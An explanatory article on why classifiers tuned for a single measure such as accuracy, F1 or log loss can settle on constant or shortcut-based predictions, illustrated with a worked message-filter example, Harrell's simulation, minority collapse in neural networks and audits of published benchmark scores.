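# Why optimising a classifier for one measure can produce a model that ignores its input, and how joint evaluation prevents it

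## What a classifier outputs and what it means to ignore the input

In machine learning, a classifier is a system that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and not spam, and a medical classifier might sort brain scans by whether they show a tumour. Developers train a classifier on examples whose correct classes they know, then test it on further examples and summarise the results with a measure such as accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. They use these measures to tune a model and to choose between models. Each measure leaves something out, and a model can score well on some of them while giving the same answer to every input.

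### From message to decision

Suppose a service needs a filter to catch harmful messages, and 100 of the 1,000 messages it receives are harmful. The base rate, which is the share of messages that are harmful, is 10%.

Most classifiers work in two stages, as Ferrer (2022) describes in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*. The first stage turns the input into scores, and the second turns the scores into a decision. For example, a filter for harmful messages converts a message's text into numbers and uses them to calculate a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.45 stands for a 45% chance that the message is harmful. The operator sets a threshold, and the filter treats any message that scores above it as harmful. With a threshold of 0.50, the filter lets this message through, but with a threshold of 0.30 it blocks it. To judge whether either decision was right, someone has to establish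 separately whether the message was harmful.

The decisions need not correspond one to one with the classes. In Ferrer's medical example, the classes are "tumour" and "no tumour", but the doctor can operate, send the patient home, or order more tests. A message filter could likewise pass doubtful messages to a person.

Someone chooses the threshold after training. EPFL's *Evaluating a classifier*, a page of university course notes, points out that moving it changes none of the model's parameters or probabilities. It can change the decisions a great deal. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails with spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, and a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Google also warns that 0.5, though intuitive, is a poor choice when one kind of error does more harm than the other or when one class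 is much rarer.

Commercial filters have the same structure. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free filter of harmful content, describes a model that returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag for each of 13 categories. In the sample output, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence, which is flagged as true, and about 0.38 for graphic violence, which is flagged as false. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

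A newer kind of product, the decision model, returns a typed answer with probabilities instead of text. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha and Husain, 2026) reports that the interfaces to current decision models set the threshold at 0.50 by default, and that many people leave it there without checking. In the guide's hypothetical example, a model gives every faulty case a score of 0.40 and every sound case 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate the two perfectly, but the default would catch none of the faulty cases.

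### Three filters and their errors

Three filters for the 1,000 messages show how differently models can behave behind similar numbers.

The constant filter gives every message a harm probability of 0.10, the base rate. It is a constant classifier, meaning its output is the same for every input. Practitioners build constant classifiers on purpose, as baselines for real models to beat. The Python library scikit-learn includes one, and its documentation page, *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*, explains that the predictions ignore the input features. By default, the classifier learns the share of each class from the training labels, returns those shares as its probabilities, and always predicts the most frequent class. A user can compute its accuracy without the test inputs and get the same result.

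The two-score filter gives a score of 0.45 to 160 messages, of which 72 are harmful, and 0.033 to the other 840, of which 28 are harmful. Both scores match the actual rates of harmful messages, which are 45% and about 3.3%. The filter is useful, though not brilliant, because 72% of the harmful messages are in the 16% of traffic with the higher score, and a moderator with limited time can check those messages first.

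The shifted filter divides the messages into the same two groups but gives them scores of 0.99 and 0.60. It correctly ranks the riskier group higher, but its probabilities are far too high. In *Beyond Ranking*, Lin (2026) found a similar pattern in a decision model called Jev. It ranked search results better on average than several older models, but in one test set, human assessors had judged relevant only 66% of the query-text pairs that it scored above 0.9. Lin attributes this mostly to an error of scale.

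To see what a filter does with its scores, one fixes a threshold and counts four outcomes. A true positive is a harmful message that the filter blocks, and a false positive is a harmless message that it blocks. A false negative is a harmful message that it lets through, and a true negative is a harmless one that it lets through. The table of these counts is the confusion matrix. For the two-score filter with a threshold of 0.30 it looks like this:

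| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 72 true positives | 88 false positives |
| Let through | 28 false negatives | 812 true negatives |

Some sources, scikit-learn among them, put the true classes in the rows instead, so it pays to check before reading such a table. The same counts for all three filters, at two thresholds each, are:

| Filter | Threshold | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
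|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| Constant | 0.05 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-score | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| Two-score | 0.30 | 72 | 88 | 28 | 812 |
| Shifted | 0.50 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted | 0.80 | 72 | 88 | 28 | 812 |

The constant filter is useless at any threshold because it can only block everything or nothing. Each of the other two filters can also block just the riskier 160 messages, but only if the operator sets the threshold between its two scores. At a threshold of 0.50, the two-score filter lets everything through and the shifted filter blocks everything, even though their scores still depend on the message. A system can therefore ignore its input at the decision stage even when its model has learned something, and changing the threshold fixes this without replacing the model.

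### What the common measures ask

Six measures come up repeatedly. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the true class. Loss, which training tries to reduce, is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the true class. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 45% of the messages it scores at 0.45 are harmful. Discrimination is how well the scores separate the classes, whether or not they are calibrated. Expected cost is the average cost of the decisions, given the cost assigned to each kind of error. Latency is the time from request to answer.

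### How a trivial solution comes about

A trivial solution is a model that scores well on the measure in use while ignoring the input, or the part of the input that carries the answer. It can have different causes, which require different remedies.

In some cases no model can score better on the measure than a constant classifier, though others may tie with it. Calibration is the plainest example, because a model whose constant confidence equals its accuracy is perfectly calibrated, as the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes. The same can happen with accuracy. If a filter can learn only which of the two groups a message belongs to, letting everything through is the most accurate policy, with 900 correct decisions against 884 for blocking the riskier group. More data of the same kind or longer training will not help in these cases, because the constant classifier is already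 optimal for the measure and inputs the developers chose. They have to change the measure or give the model more informative inputs.

In other cases, a constant classifier is not optimal but comes so close that it still results from training or selection. Google's page mentions a mailbox in which only 0.01% of emails are spam. A filter that never flags anything is wrong about once in 10,000 emails, so a perfect filter would be only 0.01 percentage points more accurate. A random test set of 5,000 such emails would more often than not contain no spam, and the two filters would then tie. Anyone who broke the tie by choosing the filter that is simpler or needs less computation would choose the one that never flags anything.

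Training can also produce a nearly constant model when the model is too simple for the task, but such a model scores badly, so it is not a trivial solution. EPFL's course notes include an experiment with points scattered over a square, where a point is likely to be positive if its two coordinates have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. Logistic regression, which can only add up weighted coordinates, was trained on 600 of these points and separated the classes no better than chance on 4,000 new ones. A larger first coordinate makes a positive more likely in one half of the square and less likely in the other, so by symmetry the two effects cancel and the best available weights are close to zero. EPFL concludes that this family of models cannot express the boundary and that changing the threshold will not help. The measure is not at fault, because a more flexible model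 could reach a much lower loss.

The least obvious trivial solution is a model whose output varies with the input but relies on a shortcut, something that accompanied the answer in the training data but does not in use. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a study of systems that predict how well an algorithm will perform on a given problem, defines this formally by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, so the spurious part and the answer are dependent given the core part. During deployment, they are independent given the core part. Shortcut learning means that the predictor relies on the spurious part.

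If most of the harmful examples in a message filter's training data came from one forum whose posts all ended with the same footer, the filter might learn to detect the footer and largely ignore the words above it. It would still score very well on test messages from the same collection.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) compared models trained on clean recordings with models trained on recordings that had a second, spurious sound as context. It then tested the models trained with context both with and without it. For four pairs of sounds, including bird with wind and car with male speech, performance fell significantly without the context. For a fifth pair, dog with clock, the study found no evidence of a shortcut. A misleading cue in the training data can therefore lead to a shortcut but does not always do so, and finding out requires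 testing the trained model.

One way to run such a test is to show a model each part of the input separately. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) used small pictures of clothing with an added cue that correlated with the class (a coloured patch, a particular background or an overall tint). One set of test images kept the garment and replaced everything else with an average background, while another kept only the cue. For the background cue, the researchers also filled in the area where the garment had been, so that its outline could not reveal its shape. The cue in the second set matched the class perfectly, so a model that had learned only the cue could score up to 100% on pictures with no clothing in them.

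### Why a good score can hide all this

Accuracy, loss, calibration, discrimination and expected cost are all computed from a list of pairs, each containing the model's prediction and the true class. The list does not include the input message. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) state formally that accuracy and calibration are properties of the joint distribution of the prediction and the true state. Any two models with the same joint distribution get the same score, however they arrived at their predictions.

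*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes perfect calibration by comparing the real world with a hypothetical one in which outcomes occur with exactly the probabilities the model outputs. The model is perfectly calibrated if the pairs of prediction and outcome have the same distribution in both worlds. The constant filter meets this condition because its prediction is always 0.10 and 10% of messages are harmful in both worlds.

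Most measures also use only part of what the pairs contain. Accuracy and expected cost depend only on the decisions, so at a threshold of 0.50 the constant filter and the two-score filter get identical results. Ferrer notes that, in general, two sets of probabilities that lead to the same decisions have the same expected cost, although one might serve much better if the prices or the base rate changed. A measure of discrimination that uses only the order of the scores cannot distinguish the two-score filter from the shifted one. Calibration error is practically zero for both the constant filter and the two-score filter. The two-score filter therefore ties with a worse filter on each of these measures, but it is the only one of the three that does well on both calibration and discrimination.

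Adding measures in this way does not expose a shortcut. If the test messages contain the same misleading footer as the training messages, a filter that relies on the footer can score well on every measure. Evaluators have to change the test messages to distinguish it from a filter that has learned to recognise harmful text.

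## Accuracy and F1: when giving one answer to everything scores best

### The most accurate filter may block nothing

Suppose a message has probability *p* of being harmful, given everything the filter can read in it. Calling it harmful is right with probability *p*, and calling it harmless with probability 1 − *p*. Expected accuracy is the average, over all messages, of the probability that the filter's label is right, so it is highest when the filter picks the likelier class for each message. That means calling a message harmful only if *p* is above 0.5. *Supervised Classification* (2017), an overview of the field, makes this argument and calls the resulting rule by its standard name, the Bayes classifier. No other rule that uses the same inputs has a higher expected accuracy, which is why *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) describes it as the benchmark for judging a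 classifier's accuracy.

If no message has a harm probability above 0.5, the most accurate rule is to call every message harmless. The two-score filter's riskier group is only 45% harmful, so the filter is most accurate when it lets everything through, even though nothing has gone wrong in training. Its accuracy is then 90%, the same as the constant filter's, although only the two-score filter's output carries any information about the message.

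The lower the base rate, the stronger the evidence has to be. At a base rate of 10%, the odds against a message being harmful start at 9 to 1, so a feature of the text can push *p* above 0.5 only if it is more than nine times as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones. The riskier group contains 72% of the harmful messages and 9.8% of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 7.4, which is strong evidence but not enough. In Google's example of a mailbox with 0.01% spam, the ratio would have to exceed 9,999.

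A cruder or less useful model can have the higher accuracy, which practitioners call the accuracy paradox. The problem is older than machine learning. In 1884, J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of the forecasts in an experimental tornado programme had been correct, counting correct forecasts of no tornado. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how critics responded within six months. Tornadoes are rare, so a forecaster who never predicted one would also have been right nearly every time. Finley's forecasts did contain information, but the percentage correct could not show it. They were 36% more accurate than chance, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR.

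### Harrell's simulation

Accuracy can also mislead someone who is choosing what information to give a model. The biostatistician Frank Harrell demonstrated this with 400 simulated subjects, 57% of whom had a disease. A later article on the same example, *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017), gives the formula behind the data. The log odds of disease were 0.04 × (age − 50), plus 0.75 for men, so both age and sex had real and fairly strong effects. Harrell fitted four logistic regression models and classified a subject as diseased if the predicted probability was above 0.5. Harrell (2010), in *Information Allergy*, reports these results:

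| Predictors in the model | C-index | Chi-square | Proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.592 | 10.5 | 0.622 |
| Sex | 0.589 | 12.4 | 0.588 |
| Age and sex | 0.639 | 22.8 | 0.600 |
| None (constant) | 0.500 | 0.0 | 0.573 |

The C-index, also called AUC, is the chance that a random diseased subject gets a higher predicted probability than a random healthy one. The chi-square measures how much better the model fits the data than a model with no predictors. Both are highest for the model with age and sex, and a test of whether sex adds anything to age gives a P value of 0.0005. The proportion correct, however, is highest when sex is left out, so a developer who selected models by accuracy would have discarded a real predictor.

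Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold. Raising a diseased subject's probability from 0.51 to 0.90 adds nothing to accuracy, while raising it from 0.4999 to 0.5001 adds 1/400. Under Harrell's formula, men are more likely than not to have the disease from about age 31 and women from age 50. Compared with using a cut-off of age 50 for everyone, knowing a subject's sex therefore changes the best decision only for men between about 31 and 50, though it changes the probability for all subjects.

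Someone who knew the true probabilities could not lose expected accuracy by also taking sex into account, so the simulation does not show that real predictors lower accuracy in general. The drop from 0.622 to 0.600 amounts to about nine subjects in one sample, and another sample might not show it. But developers choose between models using samples like this one, and here the chi-square showed an effect that accuracy did not. The 2017 article also mentions analysts who reported an accuracy of 0.97 without noticing that 98% of their cases belonged to one class.

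### Precision, recall and F1

When one class is rare, evaluators often replace accuracy with measures that concentrate on that class. Precision is the share of blocked messages that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter blocks. F1 is their harmonic mean, which in terms of the four counts is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

At a threshold of 0.30, the two-score filter has a precision of 72/160 = 0.45, a recall of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.554. The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so a filter that lets everything through scores 0. F1 therefore rules out that trivial solution, but it can favour the opposite one, which is to block everything.

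To see this, take a filter that blocks a random share *q* of the messages, with a base rate of *b*. Out of *n* messages it blocks *qn*, and *bn* are harmful. On average *bqn* are both. The denominator of F1 is the number of blocked messages plus the number of harmful ones, so the expected value is

F1 = 2*bqn* / (*qn* + *bn*) = 2*bq* / (*b* + *q*).

When a filter blocks messages at random, its expected precision equals the base rate however many it blocks, while its recall equals the fraction blocked. Blocking more therefore raises F1, because recall rises and precision stays the same. At a base rate of 10%, blocking a random tenth of the messages gives an F1 of 0.100, blocking half gives 0.167 and blocking everything gives 0.182. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove the general result in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*: if a classifier gives every case the same score,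 labelling every case positive maximises its expected F1. The constant filter should therefore block everything to maximise F1, even though it would maximise accuracy by letting everything through.

In the worked example, F1 does distinguish the constant filter, because 0.182 is far below 0.554. But the score for flagging everything, 2*b*/(1 + *b*), depends heavily on the base rate *b*. It is 0.667 when half the cases are positive and 0.947 when 90% are. Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, ask what it means for a model to achieve an F1 of 0.8. A model can get that score by flagging every case if two thirds of the test cases are positive.

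F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If the evaluator treats "harmless" as the positive class, letting everything through has an F1 of 0.947, which is again higher than the 0.933 for blocking the riskier 160 messages.

Averaging F1 over many labels can hide the problem. Lipton and colleagues trained a model to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms, then set a separate threshold for each term to maximise the average F1 over all terms. The model assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. It had practically no information about these terms, possibly because compressing the training data had removed the rare words that predicted them, so the best policy for each term was to assign it freely. The F1 for "Platypus" was below 0.0005, which would rule out a model with only that label, but the system as a whole could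 still score well. If developers instead pool all the decisions and compute a single F1, the best policy for a rare term that the model cannot predict is never to assign it.

The theorem is about expected scores, and tuning on real samples can give a different result. In simulations with classifier scores that carried no information, Lipton and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 on a million cases and repeated this 10,000 times for each base rate. As the base rate fell, the chosen thresholds shifted from flagging nearly everything to flagging nearly nothing. When positives are very rare, flagging a single case that happens to be positive can give a higher F1 than flagging every case.

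### Measures that give constant classifiers a fixed score

For many common measures, Van de Bijl and colleagues calculated the best expected score of a classifier that flags a random selection of cases. The best such classifier for most measures flags all or nearly all cases, or none or nearly none. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that no other classifier that ignores the input scores higher on average, provided the measure does not depend on the order of the cases. An evaluator can compare a model's score with this baseline, or use a measure whose baseline is always the same.

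Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful messages that the filter blocks and the share of harmless messages that it lets through. A filter that blocks a random share *q* of all messages is right on *q* of the harmful ones and 1 − *q* of the harmless ones, which averages to 0.5 for any *q*, including *q* = 1 (blocking everything) and *q* = 0 (blocking nothing). With *n* classes, a classifier that ignores its input scores 1/*n*, as Opitz (2024) shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, where the measure is called macro recall.

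The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between predicted and true classes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and random blocking scores 0 on average. For a constant classifier, the formula is undefined because its numerator and denominator are both zero. The sensible convention is to assign 0, which gives constant classifiers the same score that random ones get on average.

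These are the scores of four policies for the 1,000 messages, with averages for the random one:

| Policy | Accuracy | F1 (harmful) | F1 (harmless) | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | 0.900 | 0 | 0.947 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Block everything | 0.100 | 0.182 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Block a random half | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.643 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Block the riskier 160 | 0.884 | 0.554 | 0.933 | 0.811 | 0.509 |

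Only the last two columns give the first three policies the same score.

In *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a formal requirement, the constant-baseline property. A measure has this property if randomly assigning cases to predicted classes of fixed sizes gives the same expected score whatever those sizes are. Balanced accuracy, the Matthews correlation and Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, have the property, but accuracy and F1 do not.

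The definition leaves out predictions that put every case in one class, so the property does not strictly cover constant classifiers. If every case really belonged to that class, such a prediction would be perfect and would have to get the maximum score, which would contradict a fixed baseline. A constant classifier's balanced accuracy of 0.5 follows from the formula, and its Matthews score of 0 is a convention.

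Gösgens and colleagues also proved that no measure for two classes can combine a constant baseline with two other desirable properties. The first is monotonicity, which means that correcting an error must raise the score. The second is that some linear rescaling turns the score into a distance, so two labellings that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. The proof takes a test set with one positive case and compares a prediction that flags one wrong case with a prediction that flags two. Monotonicity requires the first to score higher. A constant baseline requires one random flag and two random flags to have the same expected score. Combined with the distance property, this forces the second prediction to score at least as high as the first, which contradicts monotonicity.

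Accuracy is monotone and one minus accuracy is a distance, and a measure with both properties cannot have a constant baseline. For detecting trivial solutions, the distance property is the obvious one to give up, because it is useful mainly when the labels are approximate and a good score against them should imply a good score against the true labels.

Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, falls in between. Opitz shows that with *n* classes, a classifier guessing at random cannot score more than 1/*n*, and reaches that only if it predicts each class as often as it occurs in the data. In the worked example, letting everything through scores 0.474 and blocking everything scores 0.091.

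### What balanced measures still miss

Like accuracy, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation depend only on the decisions. At a threshold of 0.50, the two-score filter therefore has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a Matthews correlation of 0, the same as the constant filter. With a suitable threshold, the shifted filter scores as well as the two-score filter, even though its probabilities are inflated.

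The best threshold differs from measure to measure. For accuracy it is 0.5, and for balanced accuracy it is the base rate, here 0.10. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) extends the balanced accuracy result, which was already known, to more than two classes. Lipton and colleagues show that, if the probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold for F1 is half the best achievable F1, here 0.277. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) finds that the best threshold generally depends on the measure, the class shares and the distribution of the inputs within each class.

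Gösgens and colleagues compared six thresholds for a rain-forecasting model at the Russian company Yandex, using 12 days of data. Accuracy and balanced accuracy ranked pairs of thresholds differently in 96.5% of comparisons, because accuracy was higher at high thresholds and balanced accuracy was higher at low ones. Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation ranked them differently in 52% of comparisons, although both have a constant baseline. Requiring a constant baseline therefore excludes some bad measures but does not determine which of the remaining ones to use.

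Balanced accuracy can also be high when nearly every positive prediction is false. Suppose 100 of a million messages are harmful, and a filter blocks 90 of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.945, but only 90 of the 10,089 blocked messages are harmful, a precision of 0.9%. The Matthews correlation is only 0.09 because it falls when precision is low. Whether so many false positives are acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which neither measure accounts for.

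### Published scores no better than a constant answer

*Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined models that predict whether a person in a building would prefer to be cooler, warmer or neither. These models pool data from similar people so that a newcomer needs to answer few survey questions. An earlier study had reported that they improved predictions as measured by micro F1, which equals accuracy when each case has exactly one class. That study had not compared them with a model that always gives the same answer.

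In a new dataset of 72 people, always predicting the most common answer had a median score of 0.75. The best pooled models scored about 0.76, and a general model trained on everyone scored 0.74. In one of the original datasets, with 20 people, the best pooled model scored 0.69 and the constant answer scored 0.64. The general model was right in 2,167 of that dataset's 4,620 cases (46.9%), whereas always answering "no change" would have been right in 2,620 (56.7%).

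The pooled models had a macro F1 of around 0.3 in both datasets, barely above the constant answer. Hirsch and colleagues also found that guessing at random in proportion to a person's usual answers worked better than the pooled models. That comparison is a little unfair, because the guesses used ten of the person's own responses and the pooled models are meant for people with few or none. Models trained on each person's own data had the highest macro F1, so the measurements do carry some information. For one participant, however, such a model missed all six requests for a change and was right 224 times out of 231, while answering "no change" every time would have been right 225 times.

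A score slightly above the fixed baseline may also be due to chance. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025), a review of research on recognising emotional states with the DEAP dataset, found seven studies whose results, within their own error margins, overlapped with chance level on at least one task. None of the seven acknowledged the overlap.

The constant answer can also come from the scoring software. Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026), in *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*, audited a set of financial tests for language models. One test, Headlines, consists of nine kinds of yes-or-no question about news headlines. Its scorer records "Yes" only if the output is exactly that word, and "No" otherwise. A model that never produces the exact word gets an F1-based score of 0.5995, and nine of the 34 published scores equal that number to four decimal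 places. Cao and colleagues reran five of these nine models and found that none had ever produced an output the scorer would accept as "Yes". One output gave the correct answer, "Yes", twice with blank lines in between, and the scorer recorded it as "No".

A better trivial solution for Headlines is to give the most common answer to each kind of question without reading the headline. It scores 0.7569, and only four of the 34 published results are higher. The software does not fully explain the low scores. When Cao and colleagues cut each output at the first line break, two of the five test runs that had been stuck at the score for always answering "No" improved and three got worse, but all five remained less accurate than the trivial solution.

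In another test, models classify loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, and the scorer records "good" when it cannot find an answer. One model gave no usable answer to 199 of the 200 questions and scored 66%, the share of good risks in the data, while a model that answered every question scored 35%.

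## Training loss: why models settle on class frequencies or collapse to one class

### Log loss, the Brier score and the best constant

Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold, so a training procedure can rarely use it to determine how to improve the model. Developers therefore train on a loss computed from the model's predicted probabilities.

The usual choice is log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. If a filter gives a message a 0.45 probability of being harmful, the log loss is −ln 0.45 = 0.80 if the message is harmful and −ln 0.55 = 0.60 if it is harmless. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability of harm and the outcome, counting harmful as 1 and harmless as 0. For the same message, it is 0.55² = 0.30 if harmful and 0.45² = 0.20 if harmless. Evaluators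 average each measure over all messages, and lower is better.

Suppose a filter has to give every message the same probability *c*, and the base rate is *b*. Its average Brier score is

*b*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *b*)*c*² = *b*(1 − *b*) + (*c* − *b*)².

Only the last term depends on *c*, and it is zero when *c* = *b*. The average log loss, −*b* ln *c* − (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *c*), is also lowest when *c* = *b*. The best constant prediction is therefore the base rate, which the constant filter gives. No filter that ignores the messages can do better than the constant filter's log loss of 0.325 or Brier score of 0.090.

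A loss is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, traces these rules back more than 70 years and notes that many people use one without knowing it. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists the log and Brier scores as strictly proper. The zero-one score, which counts only whether the decision was right, is proper but not strictly so, which is why the constant filter and the two-score filter can have the same accuracy. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that some authors define the scores so that higher is better, so readers have to check which direction a paper uses.

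Under a strictly proper rule, the expected loss on each message is lowest when the filter reports that message's own harm probability, given what the filter can read. A constant can match only one value. If the probability varies between messages, the constant has to lose on some of them. For the Brier score, the cost of ignoring the input is exactly the variance of the true probabilities. In the worked example, the two groups differ from the base rate by 0.35 and 0.067, so the cost is 0.16 × 0.35² + 0.84 × 0.067² = 0.023, the difference between the first two rows here:

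| Filter | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| Two-score | 0.233 | 0.067 |
| Shifted | 1.164 | 0.383 |

The shifted filter does much worse than the constant one, although replacing its two scores with better ones would make it identical to the two-score filter. The total loss doesn't show this, but splitting it into calibration and discrimination parts would.

So the constant filter is never the overall optimum when the input carries information the model can use, but training can still end at or near it for several reasons.

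### Weak signals

Suppose a filter can detect only which of two equally large groups a message belongs to. In one group 11% of messages are harmful, and in the other 9% are. If the filter predicts exactly these rates, its expected log loss is only 0.0006 lower than the 0.325 of a constant filter that predicts 10% for every message. On about three in ten random test sets of 1,000 messages, its loss would be higher than the constant filter's.

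That filter uses the true rates, but a real one has to estimate them. By a standard approximation, each extra number that a model estimates from *n* examples adds about 1/(2*n*) to its expected log loss on new data. So with fewer than about 900 training messages, a filter that used the groups would do worse on average than one that ignored them.

Regularisation can remove a weak signal altogether. Developers often add a penalty to the loss that grows with the squared size of the model's weights, to keep the model from fitting noise. With a single weight, this penalty is negligible near zero, so it shrinks the best weight but doesn't make it zero. In a neural network, however, a signal passes through several layers, and its effect on the output is a product of weights. If the effect is *z* = *wh* and the penalty is (λ/2)(*w*² + *h*²), the smallest penalty that can produce *z* is λ|*z*|. This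 penalty rises in a straight line from zero, so if using the signal reduces the loss more slowly than the penalty rises, the best model ignores the signal. If the filter in the example raises the log odds of harm by *z* in one group and lowers them by *z* in the other, log loss at first falls by 0.01 per unit of *z*. With λ above 0.01, the constant filter minimises the penalised loss exactly. With harm rates of 10.1% and 9.9%, it does so for any λ above 0.001.

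Networks also tend to learn the class frequencies before anything else. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck and Bauer, 2024) describes an early phase of training in which a network's outputs match the distribution of the training labels, whatever the input. Rubruck and Bauer proved that this phase must occur in deep linear networks (those with no nonlinear steps between layers) that have bias terms, which are constants a layer adds regardless of its input. They also observed it in convolutional networks that classified images and in people learning a similar task. Networks normally leave this phase, but one with only a weak signal to learn from may still be in it when the developer stops training.

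### One bad error can outweigh everything else

Log loss has no upper limit. If the two-score filter gave nine of the 28 harmful messages in its low-score group a harm probability of 0.000001 instead of 0.033, and its other predictions stayed the same, the loss on each of the nine would rise from 3.4 to 13.8. This would add 94 to the filter's total log loss, which had been 92 lower than the constant filter's. Its average log loss would then be 0.327, slightly worse than the constant filter's.

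At a threshold of 0.30, the filter's decisions have not changed, but a developer choosing the filter with the lower log loss would discard it and keep the constant filter. The Brier score, which cannot exceed 1 for any message, rises only from 0.0667 to 0.0673.

Something similar happened in the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge, a machine learning contest that ranked entries by log loss. One good entry made a wrong prediction with very high confidence on a single test example, and would have won without that example.

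Whether an unbounded loss is fair depends on what the probabilities are for. Most real-world losses are bounded, so a single error should not usually outweigh everything else a system does. An unbounded loss also makes comparisons unstable, because one can construct two systems whose typical ranking keeps reversing as the test set grows. But a filter that gives nine harmful messages a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful has a serious fault, and an operator who used its probabilities to decide which messages nobody needs to check would want to know.

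A common compromise is to set a floor under the probabilities before computing the loss. With a floor of 0.001, the altered filter's log loss would be 0.264, again well below the constant filter's. However, all probabilities below the floor then give the same loss.

### Imbalance and minority collapse

An average loss gives little weight to rare classes, which affects what a network learns and when. Ismail (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained networks on datasets with different degrees of imbalance and tracked each class separately. The networks learned the classes at a similar pace when the data was balanced, but at first learned only the majority class when it was imbalanced. They later overfitted the minority examples, so what they had learned about them did not carry over to test data.

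With more than two classes, a network can lose the ability to tell the rare ones apart. Its last layer scores each class by multiplying that class's weights by the features, the numbers that earlier layers compute from the input. If two classes have the same weights, they get the same probability whatever the input. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) predicted that this would happen to all the rare classes at once if the imbalance was large enough, and called it minority collapse.

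To make the problem tractable, Fang and colleagues treated the features as numbers that training could set freely, and limited the average squared size of the features and of the weights. These limits restrict how far the network can separate the classes. Most of the loss comes from the majority classes, so the best solution spreads their weights far apart and lets the weights of the minority classes move together. They proved that the minority weights approach one another as the ratio of majority to minority class size grows without limit. In their numerical solutions, the minority weights became identical at a finite ratio.

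Fang and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. They trained image classifiers on ten classes, of which three, five or seven were majority classes. In a ResNet18 network with seven majority classes, the weights for the minority classes pointed in the same direction once the ratio reached 3,000 on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and 5,000 on CIFAR10 (small photographs).

A network called VGG11 was trained on 6,000 pictures from each of seven clothing classes and six from each of the other three, a ratio of 1,000 to one. It classified 69% of all test pictures correctly but only 17% of those from the three minority classes. Lack of minority data was only part of the reason, since accuracy on the minority classes also fell when Fang and colleagues added majority pictures and kept the minority pictures the same.

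The usual remedy is oversampling, or repeating the minority examples during training. It raised VGG11's accuracy on the minority classes from 17% to 31%, and its overall accuracy from 69% to 73%. A ResNet18 network in the same setting improved only from 5.5% to 8.1% on the minority classes. Repeating each minority picture 1,000 times, which would have balanced the classes completely, never gave the best test accuracy.

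Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived the exact threshold for a similar model with penalties instead of fixed limits. If λ is the geometric mean of the penalties on weights and features, *N* is the number of training examples and *n* is the number in each minority class, the minority classes collapse when

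λ > √*n* / *N*.

A test of the formula used a ResNet18 network, with five classes of 500 photographs and five of 100. The formula gives a threshold of 10/3,000 = 0.0033, and the minority classes collapsed at that value. With λ fixed at 0.005, which is a strong penalty, a 3 to 1 ratio between the large and small classes was enough to cause collapse. With λ at 0.0005, the formula gives a ratio of 39 to 1.

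At a higher penalty, the majority classes collapse too, and the network makes the same prediction for every input. The theory was less accurate here. In the first experiment, it predicted complete collapse at a penalty of 0.0075, but the network had already collapsed at 0.0069.

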